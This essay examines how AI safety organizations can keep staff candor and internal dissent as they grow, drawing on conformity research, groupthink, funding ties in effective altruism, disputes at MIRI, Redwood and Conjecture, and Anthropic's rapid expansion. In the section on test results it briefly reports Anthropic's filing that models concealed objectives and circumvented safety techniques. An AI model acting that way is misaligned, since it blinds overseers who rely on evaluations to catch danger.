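# Keeping Candor and Internal Disagreement Alive as AI Safety Organizations Grow

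## What candor means in an AI safety organization, and what growth changes

AI safety organizations are the companies, nonprofits and public institutes that try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some train AI models and study the dangers of the models they train. Others write standards, test models built elsewhere, or research alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Leaders in all of these organizations depend on their staff to tell them about problems, because a chief executive does not run the safety tests and a nonprofit director rarely reads a project's raw data. Staff may have good reason to soften bad news or withhold it.

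Candor here means passing such news on in full and saying openly when one disagrees. A team of fifteen can manage this with little formal structure because everyone talks to everyone. That no longer works at several hundred people, let alone several thousand. Since 2023, a few AI companies have grown this way unusually quickly.

### Voice, silence and dissent

Voice is raising a concern, a disagreement or an idea at work with someone who could act on it. An engineer exercises voice by telling the manager in charge of testing about a skipped test, but not by grumbling about it to a friend. Silence is holding back a concern that one could have raised, so a person who never noticed the problem is not silent in this sense. Because silence depends on whether people have concerns, it is hard for leaders to detect. A meeting that ends without objections looks the same whether everybody agrees or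 half the people there have decided to keep quiet.

Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that nobody will punish or ridicule a person for speaking up, asking a question or admitting a mistake. It is a property of teams, so one group in a company can report failures within the hour while another waits until someone asks. Researchers usually measure it by survey. Members of a psychologically safe team can still argue often, and someone who speaks up without fear may still lose the argument.

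Dissent is disagreement with what the group or its leaders think. Someone who reports a failed test before anyone has taken a view on the result is using voice but not dissenting. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view, not someone the chair has assigned to argue it.

### Four kinds of unwelcome message

Staff at AI safety organizations bring their leaders at least four kinds of unwelcome message: a bad test result, a broken commitment, a failing research project, and disagreement with strategy. These messages differ in who holds the evidence and what would settle the matter, and a process that handles one kind well may handle another badly.

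When a model fails a safety test before the lab has released it, nobody outside can repeat the test, so regulators and the public learn of the failure only if someone inside tells them. Test results can also be less certain than they look. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the registration document that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling stock to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". A passed test then calls for candor too, because the researcher who ran it may suspect that the model hid something but have no measurement to prove it. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*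 (Rai) reports that Anthropic told investors it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, so fewer people may handle the raw evidence.

Companies do disclose some of this. In the first risk factor of its IPO prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic admits that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". But a prospectus is written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that this one contained little about the risks to everyone else. A decision to release or hold a model also depends on which model failed which test last week, and a general admission doesn't include that detail.

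Candor about a broken commitment means saying that the organization is not doing something it promised. One example of a commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Outsiders can read such a promise but can rarely check whether the organization is keeping it. Suppose a policy requires certain safeguards before a model passes a given level of capability. Only staff know when the model passed that level and whether the safeguards worked by then.

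An organization breaks a commitment when its conduct contradicts the text in force at the time, which can in principle be proved from dates and records. This is easy to confuse with changing the commitment. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge early in 2026 to stop training past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, citing competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. Anthropic made that change in public, and an employee who thinks it was wrong disagrees with the company's strategy.

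A failing research project gets less attention, perhaps because nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a team spends a year on a method for detecting deception in models and finds that it works on small models but fails on large ones. The person who knows this best is often the project's lead, whose standing and budget depend on its success. Outsiders mostly see the work that a lab chooses to publish, so a method can be abandoned without their knowing. This does harm when someone else relies on the method. A lab that counts it among its safeguards is less protected than it believes, and a funder who supports a nonprofit based on its reports will keep paying for work that has failed.

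No test or record can settle a disagreement with an organization's strategy. One such disagreement led seven former OpenAI employees to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group had left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, though some added that personal conflicts played a part. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that continuing to develop advanced AI was reckless. On 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters.

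Outsiders can argue about strategy, but without the unreleased results and internal plans that staff have seen. They also have limited means of forcing a change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Staff who can't persuade the founders therefore have few other ways to change a decision.

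### Labs of thousands, institutes of tens

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They now employ thousands of people, sell products, and have several layers of management between a researcher and the chief executive. Part of a message can get lost at each layer. Safety nonprofits and institutes have tens or hundreds of staff and live on grants or public money. A junior researcher at one of them can usually reach the director within a day. But it is hard to raise a concern about a test anonymously when only three people ran it, and a quarrel with a funder or a well-known colleague can keep affecting someone's career because the field is small.

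Growth also changes financial incentives. Anthropic's employees and other holders had stock options worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and eligible holders could transfer only 10% of their covered securities on the first day of trading. This gave staff a financial reason to hold back news that would hurt the share price. It is unknown whether anyone has acted on it.

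Anthropic went from a small organization to a large one within four years. It grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's registration statement lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

Press figures for Anthropic's headcount lagged well behind its growth in 2026. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gave roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gave 2,500 on 26 February 2026. Fortune still printed 2,500 in June, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, an outside estimate from workforce data, gives 4,747 for that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* gave 3,500 on 17 October. The filing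 nine days later gave a number about 50% higher. It deserves the most weight because a company is legally accountable for what it tells investors. Outside estimates can also be wrong, as Revelio Labs puts Anthropic at 617 people in 2023, about twice Pasricha's figure.

As Anthropic grew, technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the company in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to a report by its own institute summarized in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. So a growing share of colleagues could not judge a test result for themselves.

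### The arithmetic of acquaintance

A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the headcount.

| People | Pairs | An organization of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | A small research team |
| 85 | 3,570 | Anthropic at the start of 2023 |
| 150 | 11,175 | A mid-sized institute |
| 940 | 441,330 | Anthropic at the end of 2024 |
| 3,500 | 6,123,250 | Anthropic in October 2026, by the press figure |
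| 5,300 | 14,042,350 | Anthropic on 30 September 2026, by its filing |

Between the end of 2024 and September 2026 Anthropic's headcount rose between five and six times, and the number of pairs about 32 times.

Suppose that any two colleagues need a half-hour conversation every three months to stay on terms where either could bring the other bad news. In a team of 15, each person would spend 7 hours a quarter on these conversations. In an organization of 150, each would spend about 75 hours, or 14% of a 520-hour working quarter. At 5,300 people, each would need some 2,650 hours, about five times as many as the quarter contains.

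Candor requires some trust between the person who has bad news and someone who can act on it, though not every pair of colleagues needs to be close. That trust also becomes less likely as an organization grows. If everyone knows 100 colleagues well, the probability that two randomly chosen people know each other well is about two in three in an organization of 150, and under 2% in one of 5,300. It is lower still across departments, because people mostly know their own team.

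Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that his openness with staff rests on trust. He told an interviewer in February 2026 that with a company of people you trust, "you can really just be entirely unfiltered", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Candor toward the chief executive is harder, because an employee who has never met him must guess how he will take bad news and has more to lose by guessing wrong. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. These five unnamed sources, most of whom had left, are weak evidence about a company of more than 5,000 people, and a spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision.

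Using AI at work may further reduce how well colleagues know each other. In Anthropic's research on its own workforce, some staff reported fewer chances for mentorship and collaboration now that they first ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. Yet time in meetings rose by 20% in a year, according to The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of the company's employment report, and Anthropic attributed this to the need for human trust and accountability.

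When organizations grow too large for everyone to know each other, they turn to rules, forums and intermediaries. A rule might require whoever runs a safety test to report any failure to a named officer within two days, so the tester does not have to guess whether the boss wants to hear it. In a forum where staff question leaders openly, hundreds of people who have never met the chief executive can see how he treats someone who objects. An intermediary outside the ordinary line of management can pass on a concern without naming the person who raised it. Rules suit test results because a failure is easy to define in advance. Disagreement with strategy needs a forum, and suspicion of a broken commitment often needs an intermediary, since the accused may manage the person reporting it. For a failing project, a review on a date fixed beforehand probably works best, because the project lead does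 not have to decide when to raise the problem.

### Dunbar's number

Managers who want to know when to make this switch often cite a figure of 150. It comes from the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed that the human brain can keep track of about 150 stable relationships. He fitted a line relating the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to group size across primate species, then extrapolated to predict the group size for humans.

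Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the exercise on complementary datasets, using methods that account for similarities between related species. Bayesian methods gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, and generalized least squares gave 16 to 42. The 95% confidence intervals were much wider, running from 4 to 520 and from 2 to 336. The three concluded that specifying any one number is futile. Dunbar objected to their method and proposed another way of fitting the line. *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, a reply by Wartel and the same two colleagues, argues that his proposal does not support the figure either, because it yields about 290 for all primates and 404 for monkeys and apes alone.

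Organizations have still used the number to plan offices. Swedish media reported in 2007 that the country's tax authority had reorganized to keep each office to 150 people or fewer, according to the researchers' announcement, carried by the blog dannyboston (2021). Lindenfors remarked in the announcement that such a plan assumes employees have no family or friends outside work. His point holds even if Dunbar is right, because a limit of 150 on all of a person's relationships would leave room for far fewer at the office.

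No exact size threshold has been established, and the half-hour example suggests why one is unlikely, because it would depend on how much contact trust requires and how much time people can spare for it. The speed of growth matters too. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so at most 37% of its staff had been there for a year. In 2023 it grew from 85 people to 300, so at most 28% of the 300 had been there since January. Newcomers made up a larger share of the company at 300 people than at 5,300, so a leader who watches only for a critical size can miss the change when it comes early.

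## Keeping independent judgment in a small, mission-driven group

Even without a hierarchy, people can feel pulled to state or adopt their group's view against their own judgment. Psychologists call this conformity pressure. In a team of fifteen where anyone can walk over to the director's desk, someone who disagrees with the other fourteen may still keep quiet, because standing alone is uncomfortable and because it is reasonable to think that fourteen intelligent people are probably right.

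### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) measured this pull in *Opinions and Social Pressure* with a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. He showed groups of seven to nine male students a card with one line and a card with three, and asked which of the three matched the first. The two wrong lines were off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. The students answered aloud in seating order. All but one were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own.

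People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. With the group against them, Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of the rigged rounds. About a quarter of them never gave in, and a few went along nearly every time. The subjects were right in almost two thirds of the rigged rounds, yet many readers took the result as proof that people blindly follow a majority. The Psychologist connects that reading with Cold War fears of brainwashing.

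Asch interviewed everyone afterwards. Some who had yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong. Others had suspected the majority of copying the first speaker but went along anyway. Asch was more worried by those who took the disagreement as a sign of some general defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. Yet nearly all the participants said that independence was better than conformity, so a team that prides itself on independent thinking may still have little of it.

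Enlarging the majority increased subjects' errors only at first. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against fifteen. A team of four can therefore put about as much pressure on its one dissenter as a group of sixteen.

A single ally made far more difference. When one other person gave the correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9% when the ally chose a line that was further off than the majority's, so a colleague who voices a mistaken doubt may still help others voice a sound one. When Asch had the ally join the majority after six rounds, subjects gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room on a pretext.

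### Money, politics and friends

Asch's subjects lost nothing by misjudging a line. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested whether people would resist the group if they were paid for correct answers. They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern, placed each in a group with five confederates, and analyzed the answers of 202 subjects. When the confederates answered wrongly, unpaid subjects also gave wrong answers in 33% of rounds, close to Asch's figure. Subjects who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong in 25%. One franc is a small reward, and the study can't show how a large one would affect conformity.

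The same subjects then answered five political questions aloud. When the confederates favored more power for trade unions, 72% of subjects did too, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate and compare it with the 33% for line judgments, but the two figures measure different things. The gap is between people pressed toward yes and people pressed toward no, and nobody answered without pressure, so the effect of pressure in either direction alone must on average be smaller than 38 points.

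Most questions in AI safety are harder than comparing lines, and people care a great deal about the answers, but caring may not make them conform less. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which payment reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. The sample was only 90 people, and later studies of payment have had conflicting results. Still, the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out has good reason to rely on the group.

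Franzen and Mader's subjects were also strangers to the confederates, and the researchers note that friends might press each other harder or tolerate dissent better. A Bosnian replication, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, found more conformity when the majority belonged to the subject's own group. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) had people discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. The study had only 58 participants, and some may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

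### Groupthink and the departure of doubters

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how groups lose independent judgment. In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, he argued that close-knit groups, cut off from outside opinion and under stress, seek agreement instead of examining their options, especially if the leader has already shown a preference. His main example was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Members of such a group censor their own doubts, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. Some shield the leader from unwelcome information.

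Janis's description of groupthink is persuasive, but its experimental support is weak. He mostly picked decisions that he already knew had failed, so his cases can't show how often close-knit groups decide well. When Matie Flowers tested parts of the theory in a laboratory in 1977, teams whose leader invited other views proposed more solutions than teams whose leader pushed his own. How close-knit the team was made no clear difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the theory as a whole. A director who wants to avoid groupthink should probably worry more about speaking first than about friendships in the team.

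Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described another way a group can lose its doubts in his 2007 post "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs." The title refers to how a gas cools when its most energetic atoms escape. He argued that after a setback, a group's moderate doubters leave before its firm believers do. Suppose that in a team of ten, two people are 30% confident in the strategy, three are 60% confident and five are 90% confident. The average is 69%. If the two skeptics quit, it rises to about 79%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once the oddest member leaves, someone else becomes the oddest.

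"Lonely Dissent", also from 2007, distinguishes joining a rebellion from starting one. A teenager who wears black to school has friends who do the same, whereas the first real dissenter might as well be wearing a clown suit. Asch's results fit this distinction well. The arithmetic of evaporative cooling is also sound, but it assumes that doubters leave first. Each organization can check this, for example by comparing what leavers and stayers wrote in past surveys.

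### Friends, flatmates and funders

Many AI safety organizations recruit from two overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong, try to correct errors in their own reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and many came to rank AI among the largest risks. A researcher in these circles may share an office, a flat and a funder with people whose work she ought to criticize. If she believes human extinction is at stake, she may also hesitate to do anything that could damage the cause.

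*Doing EA Better* (2023) argued that effective altruism is so close-knit that an applicant who offends one funder must expect the others to hear about it. About ten anonymous effective altruists wrote the paper, and most of them worked on risks to human survival. They completed it soon after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. They pointed out that one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, dominated funding in much of their field, and that many of the movement's most powerful people were or had been close friends, flatmates or partners. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's own disclosures showed that several of its grants had gone to its grantmakers' housemates and friends.

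The group's other complaint was that effective altruists defer to a few prominent thinkers because they regard them as exceptionally intelligent. They wrote that newcomers quickly absorb these thinkers' conclusions and then speak confidently about fields in which experts disagree more than the newcomers realize. The movement's online forum also gave some established users up to 16 times the voting power of others. Two senior members could therefore outvote 13 supporters of a comment and leave it with a score of minus five.

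According to *Doing EA Better*, the effective altruism movement welcomes a proposal to rate a project 12% higher but resists criticism of its basic methods or leading figures. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper that criticized common approaches to existential risk, and senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. A pseudonymous entry in a contest for criticism of the movement warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires and won nothing, but this is weaker evidence because most contest entries win nothing.

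Some readers were unconvinced. One asked for an example of a good, fundamental critique that the movement had failed to consider properly. Another, commenting on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the essay, wrote that he rejected the anticapitalist critics because their arguments were bad, not because they used the wrong vocabulary. An observer can't easily tell who is right, because the movement would hear few good critiques whether it frightened off good critics or had few to begin with.

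The authors, writing as ConcernedEAs, had reached most of their criticisms separately and then discovered in private conversation that they weren't alone, much as Asch's subjects did when an ally spoke up. They still didn't sign their names. They believed prominent funders were sincere in saying they valued pluralism, but they also looked at who received grants. They said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw costly signals that public criticism would not hurt a career. The ties between funders and grantees are on record, but it is not known how many people stay silent because of them, and the authors could document some of their examples only by revealing who they were.

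### MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI, which studies AI alignment, from 2015 to 2017. She also spent time around events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she explained that she had written little in public about those years, largely out of fear. She found it easier to write after Zoe Curzi published a well-received account of Leverage Research, another organization in the same circles. Taylor later described herself as having been a dissident in 2017, fearfully trying to learn about and share criticisms of MIRI.

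Her former employer replied carefully, accepting that she was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it and praising her research. It also worried that any reply would teach people they couldn't air a grievance without the employer responding. A colleague whose time at MIRI had overlapped almost exactly with hers offered sympathy. He saw a large difference between MIRI and Leverage but agreed that the safety of organizations in the field deserved another look. When an anonymous commenter added harsher claims about CFAR, people who had worked there called several of those claims false. Another participant admitted being afraid to write frankly because it might reflect badly on people who had made sacrifices at that participant's request, which suggests that loyalty to subordinates can silence leaders too.

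Opinion then shifted sharply after Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, commented that Taylor had left out important information about what caused her mental health problems at the time. Taylor wrote in her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, that her post had been above 200 points before his comment. By the time she wrote the follow-up, her post was at 61 and his comment was at 382. These totals don't show whether his information persuaded readers or they followed him because they trusted his judgment. A forum could learn more from its votes if it hid scores and authors' names for the first few days.

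### Redwood Research and Conjecture

In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega began publishing *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Its contributors included one senior and one junior technical researcher, who thought signing would be professionally unwise. They began with Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that had received about $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office where many Open Philanthropy staff worked. More than ten people, five of them Constellation members, told Omega that they felt pressure to conform or defer there, for example over lunch. Omega conceded that these complaints were vague.

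The main technical criticism was of a project to train a language model never to describe someone being injured. The project fell well short of that goal. Omega considered this predictable because researchers had failed at similar problems for almost a decade, and argued that a fuller literature review or a few conversations with specialists would have saved time and money.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, disagreed in part. He replied that any ambitious project that failed would look foolish in hindsight by that standard, and that people had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but pursued it badly. In his view, it should have dropped some of the later work after a month or two instead of several, and it had lost time partly because it didn't know the literature. Redwood sent corrections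 before publication and privately rejected the claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture. Another reader caught a false statement about the size of Redwood's funding. After Steinhardt's comment, some of Omega's contributors also came to think more highly of one Redwood leader's research.

The second critique, of the AI safety company Conjecture, started a similar argument about experience and results. Omega defended its skepticism by pointing to the limited research record of Conjecture's staff and leadership. In another reply, Omega insisted that the problem was the lack of a senior technical expert, not the leadership skills of Connor Leahy, who ran the company. One reader, answering Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, strongly disagreed with both critiques but still wanted more of them. He thought the most important part of the Conjecture post was its evidence about the character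 of prominent people.

The post *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepted anonymity for whistleblowing and very sensitive matters, but argued that people accused of poor research or bad character should be able to face their accusers. Omega had warned readers not to assume it was unbiased or had nothing to gain. Anonymity matters less for a claim anyone can check, such as who sits on a board, than for a report of what unnamed people said at lunch. Omega spent at least 50 hours on the Redwood post and later wished it had shown the final version to reviewers outside Redwood, who would have caught some of the post's mistakes.

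### Believers and newcomers at Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in October 2022, when it had fewer than a hundred people. His memoir, as reported in NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, describes brilliant colleagues and leaders who could be receptive to criticism. Within weeks he doubted that the company's work served its mission. "I can't win any of the arguments," he recalled thinking, and he resolved to work harder and find better evidence. Like some of Asch's subjects, he treated the disagreement as his own shortcoming. He left in 2023. A group that accepts only fully argued objections will miss those that nobody has yet managed to argue. Vendrov held a junior post, wrote much of the account from memory, and warned readers not to take it as a description of the whole company.

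Nolan reported in Fortune in November 2026 that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The headline placed effective altruists beside "IPO hopefuls", people who hope to gain from the sale of shares. Dario Amodei seems to have seen a similar divide. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning* relays an Axios report, based on one unnamed person, that he worried some recruits came for the money and not the mission.

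Other accounts from the same year describe too much agreement. In February, Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* reported that people close to the company described a "cult-like atmosphere". NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* warned of groupthink among the founders. Former employees had told its columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk when talking with other staff. Both are opinion pieces with unnamed sources, and the fact that seven founders get on well is not in itself evidence of groupthink.

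Newcomers who joined for other reasons could make it easier to question that view. But both old and new staff may hold shares, so a common financial interest can replace a common belief. Anthropic has also lost some friendly critics outside the company. Nolan quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

### Twenty people, two opinions

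Statistics offers a way to estimate what shared friends, reading and funders cost. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

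| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A group's effective number of independent judgments never exceeds 1/r, where r is the average correlation between members' judgments. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2, so adding 80 people from the same circles to a group of 20 barely raises the number. Lowering the correlation among the original 20 from 0.5 to 0.2 more than doubles it.

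Suppose the 20 are estimating how many months a new safety method needs before it works on large models, and each is typically off by six months. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by 1.3 months. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would typically be off by 4.3 months. The team is unlikely to notice the larger error, because people who share an error also agree with each other. Their estimates would scatter by only about 4.2 months around their own average, and a statistician who assumed the errors were independent would calculate that the average was typically off by less than one month.

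Adding one outsider who is no better at forecasting than the others, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, raises the number of independent judges from 1.9 to 2.1 if the team counts her as one voice among 21, and to 2.9 if it gives her estimate about a third of the total weight. So inviting a critic achieves little if the team then outvotes her. No team knows its r precisely, and the formula does not cover a bias that everyone shares, including the outsider, but it does show why agreement among twenty colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems.

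### Writing, deferring and asking outsiders

The easiest remedy is to have people write down their view before they hear anyone else's. The organizer sends out a precise question, such as the chance that a method will pass a given test by June. Everyone returns a number and a sentence of reasoning, and the organizer shows all the answers at once, with the director's included but not marked. A secret ballot after the discussion is less effective because it removes the pressure to be seen agreeing, but people have already absorbed what the others think. Researchers call the first effect normative influence and the second informational influence, though *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* cautions that comparing public with private answers, the usual way to separate the two, does so imperfectly.

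*Doing EA Better* recommends the Delphi method, in which participants exchange anonymous estimates and reasons over several rounds and can change their minds without losing face. In a team of three, members will recognize each other's writing, so the estimates won't be anonymous. Having people write down their views before discussing them won't keep those views independent either if they have already heard the director's opinion in casual conversation.

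For that reason the form should have two boxes, one for what the person concludes from the evidence she has examined herself and one for what she believes after taking other people's opinions into account. Effective altruists call the first an independent impression. Deferring is often sensible, since a new engineer should usually act on the view of someone who has studied the question for ten years. It becomes a problem when she repeats that view and someone else counts it as new evidence.

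Suppose four researchers, judging for themselves, put a method's chance of success at 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and their admired director says 80%. The average is 44%. If each researcher then moves halfway toward the director and reports only the result, their estimates become 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, and the average of all five rises to 62%. The director's opinion now carries three fifths of the weight instead of one fifth. If the researchers report both their original and revised estimates, anyone can see that four of the five people initially gave the method a 50% chance or less.

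Outside critics help most when they don't depend on the same funder or friends as the group they're criticizing. *Doing EA Better* proposes paying them and recruiting people who have left the effective altruism movement or never belonged to it. It also asks organizations to decide beforehand how they will use the criticism in making a decision. Devil's advocates and premortems can produce objections from inside the team, but they draw on what the team already knows.

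An outsider's doubt should not be enough to stop a project. Steinhardt said that a typical machine learning researcher would have called Redwood's project infeasible, but that he would not have dropped it for that reason. He conceded that some of the delay came from not knowing the literature. A specialist hired for two days at the start could have pointed the team to the relevant papers and helped it decide what result would lead it to end the project.

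## Finding where bad news is lost on the way up

When a researcher at a large lab concludes that a model failed a safety test, the news may pass through four or five managers before it reaches anyone who can delay a release. Any of those managers may soften it, hold it back or leave part of it out.

### The mum effect

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they had nothing to do with it. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran in 1970. An experimenter announced to each of 36 subjects that another participant, who was out of the room, should call home. The experimenter told some subjects that good news was waiting for him and others that bad news was. When an actor playing this participant arrived, 35 of the 36 subjects told him that there was a message.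 Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82% also told him so, but only 26% of those who had heard that it was bad did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

People are more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news to the person it concerns, which Rosen and Tesser called the mum effect. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, participants with good news and those with bad news felt equally responsible for delivering it, and almost all of them mentioned that there was a message. Similarly, someone who knows that test results are bad may tell a director only that the results are in.

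In a 1972 follow-up, subjects sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. While both actors were out of the room, a call came with the news. When the actor who wasn't expecting it came back first, 85% of subjects told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. When the actor who was expecting it came back first, every subject passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. So a project's failure may be widely known on the next team while the project's lead has heard nothing.

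Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had people give test results to an actor. Those who thought he could see them were much slower to report a bad score than a good one, while those who thought he couldn't were equally quick with both. This suggests that messengers mostly want to avoid looking callous. But Dibble (2008) pointed out in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* that most studies of this kind used strangers. He asked 165 people to report a score to either a close friend or a stranger. They waited longer before giving a bad score, and friendship made no clear difference to the delay.

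Dibble also noticed that people questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. An AI lab's staff can easily do the same by searching a safety test for bugs when a model fails it and accepting the result when the model passes. The bugs they find may be real, but they will miss the bugs that let a model pass when it should have failed. A lab can correct for this by choosing the checks in advance and running them on every result.

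Bosses seem less reluctant to give bad news to their staff. In a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher, superiors gave feedback faster to subordinates who had done poorly than to those who had done well. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who were told to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students chose to deliver refusals face to face more often than by phone or in writing, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A clear duty to deliver the news may have helped, but these messengers also had nothing to fear from the recipients. Neither experiment tested how people deliver bad news to a boss.

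### What subordinates leave out

Upward distortion occurs when subordinates soften, delay or omit unwelcome information in what they tell their superiors. They have a motive that Rosen and Tesser's subjects lacked, because the person they must tell also decides their pay and promotion. We would therefore expect ambitious people to distort more, and in 1962 William Read found that the more subordinates in industrial companies wanted to rise, the less accurately they communicated upward. Read judged accuracy by whether boss and subordinate agreed on which problems were giving the subordinate the most trouble, so some of the disagreement could have come from bosses who didn't listen.

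*Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) reports that later results on ambition were mixed. Athanassiades, who regarded distortion as a way for subordinates to get what they need, found in 1973 that it rose with ambition and insecurity in two occupational groups and was less common among people with more autonomy in their work. But a 1978 study by Charles O'Reilly and another of four organizations both concluded that ambition mattered little. By contrast, trust in the boss went with more open and accurate communication in all four of the studies that Barndt cites on the point, including Read's. These are correlations, and people may also come to trust a boss because they have told him bad news before without being punished.

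Two studies measured how much information people pass on to their superiors. O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) asked people to play managers in a personnel department and had independent judges mark in advance which items were important. The players passed 73% of all items to their superior and 72% of the important ones, so importance made almost no difference. In a 1977 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, David Boyles and Harvey Wicker simulated research and development projects. Their subjects passed on 63% of important items in one experiment and 77% in another, about ten points more than for all items.

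Some filtering is useful, since an executive can't read every log file. The harm comes from losing a quarter or more of what matters. Trust doesn't fully prevent this loss. O'Reilly found that even people who trusted their superiors were biased against passing on unfavorable information.

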